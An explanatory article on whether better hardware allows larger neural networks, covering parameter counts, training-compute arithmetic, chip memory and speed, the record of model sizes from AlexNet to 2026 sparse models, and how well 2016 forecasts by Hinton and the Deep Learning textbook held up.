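# Predictions that new hardware would allow much larger neural networks, and what they imply for AI capability

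## What makes a neural network large, and what hardware has to do with it

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told Robinson, in *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, that within five years it would be possible to train neural networks with a trillion adjustable weights, about a thousand times the practical limit at the time. Chip makers, heads of AI companies and other researchers have made similar predictions. They usually reason that better hardware will allow bigger networks, and that bigger networks will be more capable. Whether this reasoning holds depends on how much a bigger network costs to train and how much a better chip reduces that cost.

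### Parameters, training and loss

A neural network is a program very loosely modeled on a web of nerve cells. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and sends on a value that depends on the total. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, which are the numbers it adjusts as it learns. A network's size is usually measured by its parameter count. The units form layers, and each layer feeds the next. A layer's weights form large grids of numbers (matrices), so most of the network's computation is matrix multiplication.

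Training sets a network's weights. In Hinton's example, a network is given an image and should activate the unit for the kind of object in the image. At first it activates the wrong units, and a learning rule then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between its output and the correct one. A language model learns from text in much the same way. It receives a passage as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token.

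The loss is the model's average error on these guesses. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard measure of error, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.3 if it was one tenth, and zero if it was one.

Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, is usually the largest stage of training. Post-training then shapes the model for tasks such as answering questions or writing code. Running the finished model is separate from training because it produces output without changing the weights.

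### Dense and sparse models

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, is a dense model, meaning it uses all of its 175 billion parameters on every token. Many of the largest recent models are sparse. They usually use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many sub-networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes, the total parameters it stores and the active parameters it uses on each token.

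*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion total parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. It does as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 13 billion parameters, but memory has to hold all 47 billion because the next token may use any of the experts. Newer designs have a much larger gap between total and active parameters. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, under 4% of the total. Its router selects 16 of 896 experts for each token.

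A "trillion-parameter network" can therefore require very different amounts of computation, and the choice of count also affects how much larger a new model appears than earlier ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes the model as ten times the size of any earlier dense one. The paper also mentions sparse models with 100 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was less than twice as large as those.

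### What training costs

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense language model a short formula comes close:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The six is the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, performs two more multiplications of the same size for every matrix. One finds how the matrix's weights affect the loss, and the other finds how its inputs affect the loss, which is used to work out the changes to earlier layers. Each takes two operations per parameter, so the backward pass adds four, for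 a total of six. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide written at Google DeepMind, derives this matrix by matrix. Running a finished model requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token.

GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues used the more precise count of 174.6 billion parameters and got 3.14 × 10²³.

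For a sparse model, N must be the number of active parameters. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) gives the figures for K3's predecessor, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists those for Gopher and Chinchilla, two dense models from DeepMind.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
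| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10²³ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 2.98 × 10²⁴ |

Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, yet the two took almost the same amount of compute to train. Kimi K2 took about nine times as much compute as GPT-3, although it uses far fewer parameters on each token, because it was trained on much more text. Using K2's total parameters in the formula for training compute, rather than the parameters it uses on each token, would overstate its compute by a factor of 31.

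The formula is an approximation that leaves out post-training and attention, the step in which a model relates the tokens of a passage to one another. Brown and colleagues put attention at typically under 10% of the compute for the models they analysed, but the share rises with passage length. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* estimates that in a network whose layers are about 8,000 numbers wide, attention takes as much compute as everything else once passages reach about 64,000 tokens.

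### What a chip contributes

Chip makers advertise arithmetic speed more than any other figure. NVIDIA rates its current Rubin GPU at 4 petaflops, or 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 16-bit numbers, and at 35 petaflops for training with 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers take less work to multiply but are less precise, so a speed rating means little unless the number format is also given.

A chip also needs room for the weights. The Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor. The weights of GPT-3, a 2020 model, take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so they would not fit on one Rubin GPU. Training needs far more memory than the weights alone, because the backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. In an example from *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, saving all of these results for a 64-layer network that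 processes 4 million tokens at a time would take 84 terabytes. Engineers usually save some of the results and recompute the rest, which uses less memory but requires more arithmetic.

A chip's speed also depends on how quickly it can move data. Weights must travel from memory to the arithmetic units before they can be multiplied, and a Rubin GPU moves them at up to 19.2 terabytes per second. Its links to neighbouring chips carry 3 terabytes per second, which matters when a neural network is spread across several chips. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs*, a guide to Google's own AI chips, estimates speed from the limits on compute, communication and memory. Doubling a chip's arithmetic speed may barely speed up a task that is limited by data movement.

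More chips or longer training can make up for slower chips. *Transformer math*, by the research group EleutherAI, gives an equation for this in which the number of chips, times the speed each one actually reaches, times the training time, equals six times parameters times tokens. One Rubin GPU running at its full 16-bit rating would need two and a half years to perform GPT-3's training compute, if the model fitted. A rack of 72 would need under 13 days, or about 25 if the chips reached half their rated speed. With chips a tenth as fast, matching the rack would take 720 of them, while 72 would take ten times as long. A network of record size is therefore not in itself evidence of better chips, since its developer may only have bought more of them.

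Adding chips speeds up training only to a point. *How to Scale Your Model*, the book that includes the Google DeepMind guide, describes the goal as throughput that rises in proportion to the number of chips, and warns that promising designs routinely fail because they cannot run efficiently at scale. The learning process also imposes a limit. A common way to divide the work is to give each chip a share of a batch, the set of tokens the model processes between weight updates, so more chips call for bigger batches. Kaplan and colleagues found that the ideal batch for the largest models they could train was 1 to 2 million tokens. Well beyond that size, extra chips use more compute but save little time.

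### Four claims in one prediction

A prediction of much larger networks can contain four claims: hardware will improve, larger networks will become trainable, someone will build them, and they will be more capable. Hinton's sentence about a trillion weights was about what researchers would be able to train, not whether anyone would do so. He was tentative about capability, saying that a trillion weights would "maybe" be enough to exceed the brain if the networks' learning rule is better than the brain's.

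Hardware can get faster without making room for a larger network. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* lists 288 gigabytes of memory for both NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chip and its successor, Rubin, while 4-bit computing speed rises by a factor of 3.3. The same number of Rubin chips finishes the work sooner but holds no more parameters. Fitting a larger model requires linking more chips or storing each parameter in fewer bits.

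Developers may also choose not to build a network that their hardware could train. DeepMind could have used Chinchilla's compute to train another network of Gopher's size, but it trained a smaller one on more text instead. NVIDIA says that Rubin systems can train a model with a quarter as many GPUs as an earlier generation needs, and bases the figure on a sparse model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. This is a projection of what the hardware would allow, and it does not mean that anyone will build such a model.

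A larger network is not necessarily more capable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek before post-training, under the same test settings. V4-Flash, with 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones, beat the older V3.2, which has 671 billion total and 37 billion active, on a wide range of tests. But V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion total parameters, beat both almost everywhere. Size seems to help among models of the same generation, but better methods can outweigh it between generations.

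Capability can also rise without a change in size. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three weeks of extra training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. Kimi (2026) calls K3 the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters but says it trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The makers of those two closed models do not publish their sizes, so it is unclear from the ranking whether a smaller network beat a larger one.

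Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling a network's parameters, with ample data, multiplied its loss by 0.95. But loss measures prediction error, so even if this relationship is dependable, separate evidence is needed to show that lower loss leads to useful abilities.

### Scoring a prediction

The error factor is the predicted value divided by the actual one. If someone predicts that the largest neural network in a certain year will have 1 trillion parameters, and it has 200 billion, the error factor is 5. A factor of 1 means the prediction was exactly right, and a factor below 1 means it was too low.

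The yearly growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies each year. For a rise from N₁ to N₂ over t years it is

$$g = \left(\frac{N_2}{N_1}\right)^{1/t}$$

Kimi's largest model grew from 1 trillion total parameters in July 2025 to 2.8 trillion in July 2026, an annual growth factor of 2.8. If the same growth had taken two years, the annual factor would be the square root of 2.8, or about 1.7. Active parameters grew by a factor of 3.25 over the same year, so a growth figure has to specify whether it counts total or active parameters.

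The rate at which networks grow can be used to convert an error in predicted size into an error in time. A prediction ten times too high is a little over two years early when networks grow 2.8-fold a year, and more than four years early when they grow 1.7-fold a year.

### Why comparisons with the brain are loose

Predictions of this kind often take their target size from the brain, counting each synapse, or connection between nerve cells, as a parameter. In 2016 Hinton told Robinson that the brain has about a thousand trillion weights. In MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he put the figure at about 100 trillion, ten times lower, and said that GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than the brain. Dividing 100 trillion by GPT-3's 175 billion parameters gives about 570, and the older figure would give about 5,700. These are round numbers from interviews, too imprecise for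 scoring a forecast to within a factor of ten.

Having as many parameters as the brain has synapses would not make a network equivalent to a brain either, because a parameter is one stored number, whereas a synapse is a living connection whose behaviour changes over time. Brains and language models also learn from very different amounts of material. In a conversation published by AIhub, Hinton compared the brain's 100 trillion synapses with roughly 10 billion eye fixations in a lifetime, or 10,000 synapses per fixation. Kimi K2, by contrast, has about 15 training tokens per parameter. Fixations and tokens are different units, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the brain uses its connections differently from the way a language model uses its parameters.

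The date also depends on the target. If open models kept growing 2.8-fold a year from Kimi K3, they would pass 100 trillion parameters in about three and a half years, then take more than two further years to pass 1,000 trillion. A single pair of models is too little evidence to establish that growth will continue at this rate.

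## How large trained networks have become since 2012

Predictions about network size can be checked fairly reliably up to 2022, because most developers published their parameter counts. Since then, the makers of the leading closed models have mostly not published theirs, and the figures in circulation for those models are leaks or outside estimates.

### From AlexNet to GPT-4

Accounts of how networks have grown usually start with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained at the University of Toronto in 2012. It had about 60 million parameters, and training it took about a week on two gaming graphics cards. After it won that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the objects in photographs, much of the field turned to training neural networks on graphics chips. A team at Google had already trained a larger network than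 AlexNet, with about a billion connections, using 16,000 processor cores.

Language models later became the largest networks. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in June 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later, about 1,500 times as many. That is growth of nearly 40-fold a year, but the rate is so high partly because GPT-1 was small, only twice the size of AlexNet after six years of better hardware. From AlexNet to GPT-3, parameter counts grew about 2.8-fold a year.

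In January 2021 Google researchers described Switch Transformer, a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters whose router sends each token to a single expert per layer. Alibaba's M6-10T reached 10 trillion later that year. Alibaba's researchers trained it on 512 GPUs in about ten days. Even if those were the fastest chips of the time running at full rated speed, that is less than half of GPT-3's training compute. If predictions are scored by parameter count alone, networks had reached 10 trillion parameters by 2021, although M6-10T had little training for its size. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and is still among the largest dense models on record.

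GPT-4 followed in March 2023. It was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company did not disclose, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. The usual figure of 1.8 trillion parameters comes from leaks, which describe a sparse model. If that figure is right, the parameter count of the GPT series grew tenfold in the two years and nine months after GPT-3, or about 2.3-fold a year.

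| Model (developer) | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Type | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 2012 | 60 million | all | dense | disclosed |
| GPT-1 (OpenAI) | June 2018 | 117 million | all | dense | disclosed |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | all | dense | disclosed |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | small share | sparse | disclosed |
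| M6-10T (Alibaba) | October 2021 | 10 trillion | small share | sparse | disclosed |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | all | dense | disclosed |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | undisclosed | reportedly sparse | leaked |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | about 200 billion | undisclosed | undisclosed | outside estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | about 400 billion | undisclosed | undisclosed | outside estimate |
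| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | all | dense | disclosed |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | sparse | disclosed |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | mid-2026 | about 1.5 trillion | undisclosed | undisclosed | company figure for the probable base model |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | sparse | disclosed |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | sparse | disclosed |
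| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | sparse | disclosed |
| Claude Mythos and GPT-6 models (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 2026 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | none |

### Smaller models after GPT-4

Soon after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters with the race for faster processor clock speeds, which had proved a dead end. By the end of 2024 he looked right. Erdil (2024), writing for the research institute Epoch AI, concluded in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the leading models were probably about a tenth the size of GPT-4.

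OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their models' sizes, so Erdil estimated them from speed and price. On the same chips, a larger model is generally slower or more expensive to run. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million tokens of output. GPT-4 Turbo, the
version of GPT-4 that preceded GPT-4o, ran at about 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil then calculated the cost of running GPT-4, and hypothetical smaller versions of it, on NVIDIA H200 chips at $3 an hour each. To comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second at OpenAI's prices, a model would have to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters.

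Erdil's argument for the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was looser. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. A very well-optimised company might have broken even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. Anthropic presumably charges well above its costs, so Erdil guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was smaller than GPT-4, with about 400 billion parameters.

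Erdil says that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The error may be larger, because the calculation starts from the leaked size of GPT-4, and any mistake in that figure carries over to the result. Unusually efficient serving software or thin profit margins would also make a model seem smaller than it is. The open models of the time are firmer evidence. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 has 70 billion, and both outscored the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks. These results show that developers could by then match GPT-4 with a far smaller network, even if the size estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are wrong.

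Erdil gives four reasons for the change. First, demand for AI jumped after ChatGPT, so the cost of running models began to matter as much as the cost of training them. This made it worthwhile to train a smaller model on more text than would be optimal if only training compute mattered. Developers could also use a large model to teach a small one, a method called distillation, and Erdil thinks both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably made that way. Second, DeepMind's Chinchilla work had found that the best use of a given amount of training compute was a smaller model trained on more data than previously thought. Third, models had begun to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which made cheap, fast tokens more valuable. Fourth, developers were using more compute to generate synthetic training text, so they could increase the total compute behind a model without enlarging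 it.

None of these reasons is that the hardware fell short. Erdil estimated that the chips of 2024 could already run a model with 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens. That price would begin to approach the cost of hiring a person for the task, and Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer.

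Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because the Chinchilla revision was a one-time change and demand was unlikely to jump so suddenly again. The article gives an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared. The first forecast is hard to score because the companies still do not publish model sizes.

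### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. The model disappointed many observers. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. You says this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

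Although GPT-4.5 disappointed, it seems to have performed at least as well as expected for its size. To test this, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Meta's methods changed little in that time, so differences between the models should mostly reflect differences in pretraining compute. Using the Llama trend, tmychow predicted the benchmark scores of a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat them. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of size, because OpenAI's methods had presumably improved in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Still, it suggests that GPT-4.5 disappointed less because scaling had stopped working than because a competitor had got more out of a smaller model.

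GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Each earlier full generation had used about 100 times more than the one before. The publication Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have taken around 10²⁷ FLOP if it had followed that pattern.

One explanation is that OpenAI did not have enough chips. According to leaked data, GPT-4 took about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The later H100 is about three times as good, so a run a hundred times larger would need some 800,000 H100s for months. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, would need at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. OpenAI would have had to set aside around half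 its chips for three months, while it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. You adds that a hundredfold increase every two years would require a company to expand its computing capacity tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic.

The other explanation is that post-training had become a cheaper way to improve a model. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made extra post-training unusually productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.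 Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because doing so would have taken too long. Reasoning training needs many experiments and carefully prepared data, and experiments on a larger model take more time and more chips. OpenAI was under pressure to release something, since Anthropic's models were ahead in coding and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. A shortage of chips and a cheaper alternative are therefore compatible explanations, and each makes the other more plausible, since with unlimited chips OpenAI could have built a larger model and applied the new methods to it.

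Epoch AI counts only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 if we count experiments. It is also unclear whether to count a larger model's compute if OpenAI used one to write training text for GPT-5.

Both Epoch AI and You treated the dip as temporary. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, partly because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pretraining compute. In You's forecast, no training run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models without publishing their training compute.

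### The disclosed models of 2026

Total parameter counts started rising again, at least among developers who publish them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 had each reached 1.6 trillion parameters before Kimi K3 appeared in July, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* (2026). A month later, Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active parameters, according to Avcıoğlu's *Alibaba unveils 'largest, most capable' AI model Qwen3.8-Max* (2026). Another Chinese company, MiniMax, was planning a model with 2.7 trillion parameters.

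Published parameter counts are somewhat lower outside China. Elon Musk's company xAI finished training Grok V9-Medium, which has 1.5 trillion parameters, by early June. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) describes it as about three times the size of the Grok model then in service. *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi* (2026), a Russian news report, also gives Grok 4.5 about 1.5 trillion parameters, citing the researcher Min Choi, so Grok 4.5 was probably built on V9-Medium. Musk also said publicly that xAI was about to finish the first stage of training a successor with 2 trillion parameters. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral introduced Mistral Large 4 in October, with 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

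The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, the largest well-known open model two years earlier, which is 2.6-fold growth a year. Growth is only about 1.14-fold a year if measured from GPT-4, using its leaked count of 1.8 trillion parameters. K3 is also smaller than M6-10T, a model from 2021.

The number of active parameters, those a network uses on each token, has fallen while total parameters have grown. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but uses 104 billion on each token, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Qwen3.8-Max and Mistral Large 4 use even fewer, and all three are far below PaLM's 540 billion. Since 2022, the networks with published sizes have grown without doing more arithmetic per token.

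Anthropic has not disclosed the size of any Claude Mythos model, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of any GPT-6 model. Public parameter counts therefore omit some of the most capable systems of 2026, which may be considerably larger than K3.

### The record of training compute

Training compute has grown much more steadily than size. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. Over the whole period, the trend among the five largest runs rose about 10,000-fold. In a separate summary, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year and names Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run as of mid-2026. Compute rose 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4 in just over five years, or about 4.2-fold a year, which is within that interval.

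Training compute could grow this fast while models shrank because developers trained them on far more text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably had under a quarter of GPT-4's parameters, but Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Kimi K2 has nearly twice as many total parameters as PaLM but took only slightly more compute to train.

The fivefold trend also describes the biggest training runs, which often did not produce the best models. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more, but did not clearly outperform its competitors. xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but OpenAI produced the top model later that year with a smaller run.

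One independent analyst estimates that the largest models of 2026 were trained with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The analyst assumes that a leading company used about 200,000 H100 chips, or an equivalent number of Amazon's, for three months of pretraining at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed. That would be 2.6 times Grok 4's compute, and it would mean that a model passed You's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP at least a year earlier than he expected. No company has confirmed a run of this size, and the estimate is based on the chips' capacity, without direct evidence of how anyone used them.

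### How outsiders estimate compute, and how wrong they can be

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the number of training tokens, an analyst can calculate its training compute with the 6ND formula. If the developer publishes only the hardware, the analyst estimates compute from the number of chips, their rated speed, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation, which is the share of the rated speed that the chips reached. Epoch AI notes that real runs fall significantly short of the rated speed, and that the analyst sometimes also has to guess the chip or the number format.

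Mistral Large 4 is a good example of how much these guesses matter. Franzen reports that Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, each of which can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation that makes

$$4{,}000 \times 2.5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 5.2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

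which happens to equal Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If the chips reached only 20%, the answer is 1 × 10²⁵. If they kept to 40% but worked in 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed, it is 4.2 × 10²⁵. The result thus varies fourfold even though the number of chips and the approximate length of the run are public.

When neither kind of information exists, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the unknown model's compute from its score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI's researchers tested the method by treating each known model in turn as if its compute were unknown. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when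 the true value was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method tends to overestimate compute for efficiently trained models, because they score better than their compute would suggest. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how long they reason before answering.

Epoch AI labels entries in its main database, *AI Models*, by how far off they could be in either direction: a factor of 3 for "confident" records, 10 for "likely" ones and 30 for "speculative" ones. Over several years of fivefold annual growth, a tenfold error in one model's entry barely affects the trend, but it can easily reverse the order of two models released six months apart.

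Informed estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of more than nine. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model used ten times GPT-4's compute, as tmychow says, the figure is about 2 × 10²⁶. A commenter on *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 100 to 200 times Kimi K2's compute, or 3 to 6 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI still considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but the size of the drop is unknown.

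Estimates of the largest closed models' sizes are weaker again, because they add further assumptions to an uncertain compute figure. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, suggests that Claude Mythos has 5 to 10 trillion parameters or more. The reasoning starts from a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and assumes that about 120 training tokens per active parameter is the best ratio for a moderately sparse model. Putting D = 120N into the compute formula gives

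$$6 \times N \times 120N = 10^{27}, \qquad N \approx 1.2 \times 10^{12}$$

or 1.2 trillion active parameters, which the commenter multiplies by a plausible degree of sparsity. With Kimi K2's ratio of about 480 tokens per active parameter, the same run would produce only 590 billion active parameters. With Kimi K3's sparsity, on the other hand, 1.2 trillion active parameters would imply more than 30 trillion in total.

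## Researchers' predictions compared with what was built

Two predictions from 2016 about the growth of neural networks have both held up fairly well. They seem to disagree sharply because they use different measures of size. Geoffrey Hinton expected the number of weights in a network to grow a thousandfold in five years. *Deep Learning*, a leading textbook, described a trend that would make the number of neurons only about four times larger in that time.

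### Two predictions from 2016

Hinton told Robinson that it was hard to train a network with more than about a billion weights, roughly what a mouse has in one cubic millimetre of its cortex. He said that within five years "we will be able to train a trillion weights", which he compared to a cubic centimetre of cortex. A thousandfold increase in five years implies a doubling about every six months.

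Hinton did not explain how he arrived at the number. Elsewhere in the interview he said only that faster computers and bigger data sets would keep progress rapid. The forecast also required networks to grow much faster than they had been. Google's team had trained a network with about a billion connections in 2012, so the limit he described had barely moved in four years.

In the introduction to their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) plotted the number of neurons in twenty networks, from the perceptron of the late 1950s to Google's GoogLeNet of 2014. Network size had doubled roughly every 2.4 years since the introduction of hidden units, which sit between a network's input and its output. The researchers credited faster computers with more memory, along with larger datasets, and thought the trend would last for decades. At that pace, artificial networks would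 not have as many neurons as the human brain until at least the 2050s, "unless new technologies allow faster scaling".

Over five years the two doubling times give

$$2^{5/0.5} \approx 1{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{5/2.4} \approx 4.2$$

Part of this gap comes from comparing neurons with weights. If every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next, doubling the width of the layers doubles the neurons but quadruples the weights. A network with 4.2 times as many neurons could therefore have about 18 times as many weights. Hinton's forecast would still be more than 50 times higher.

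### Hinton's trillion weights

Hinton's forecast of a trillion parameters by 2021 was correct when measured by total parameters. Google's Switch Transformer reached 1.6 trillion in January of that year, an error factor of about 0.6, and Alibaba's M6-10T reached 10 trillion by October. Both are sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each input.

His prediction was less accurate for dense models. GPT-3, the largest of 2020, had 175 billion parameters, an error factor of 5.7. That factor overstates his error because GPT-3 came out about a year before the deadline. A network that doubled every six months from a billion parameters in mid-2016 would have had about 250 billion by mid-2020, only 1.5 times GPT-3's size. Google's PaLM, which appeared a few months after the deadline, had 540 billion, an error factor of 1.9.

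Hinton was also talking about what researchers would be able to train. A dense network with a trillion weights, trained on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, would have taken

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 3 \times 10^{11} = 1.8 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Google could probably have trained a dense trillion-weight network by early 2022 if it had chosen to use more weights and less text, because training PaLM took more computation than that would have required.

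It is unclear from the interview whether sparse models should count. Training a sparse model adjusts all of its weights, though only some of them on each token, so the literal wording favours Hinton. But sparsity let developers reach a trillion weights without doing the arithmetic for all of them on each token, which is a different route from the faster computers he mentioned. On any of these readings, he was much closer than someone who had expected growth to continue at its 2012 to 2016 pace.

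### The textbook's forecast, counted in neurons

To score the textbook in its own unit, we need to decide what counts as a neuron in a language model. The closest match is a unit in the feed-forward layers, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a value, much like a hidden unit in an older network. GPT-3 has 96 of these layers with 49,152 units each:

$$96 \times 49{,}152 \approx 4.7\ \text{million}$$

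Each unit in GPT-3's feed-forward layers has 12,288 incoming and 12,288 outgoing weights, and these layers hold about 116 billion of the model's 175 billion parameters.

DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model from December 2024, has many more. Its published configuration has three ordinary feed-forward layers of 18,432 units. A further 58 layers each contain 257 experts of 2,048 units:

$$3 \times 18{,}432 + 58 \times 257 \times 2{,}048 \approx 30.6\ \text{million}$$

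With 21,504 weights per unit, these account for about 658 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, so the count misses very little.

The textbook's graph runs to 2056. The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* gives the human brain "some eighty billion neurons". If the trend line reaches that number in 2056, the largest network should have had about 2.7 million neurons when GPT-3 came out and 10 million when DeepSeek-V3 did. These predictions are 0.6 and 0.3 times the actual counts. If networks kept growing from DeepSeek-V3's size at the textbook's pace, they would match the brain's neuron count in about 2052, so the forecast still looks reasonable eight years after the book appeared.

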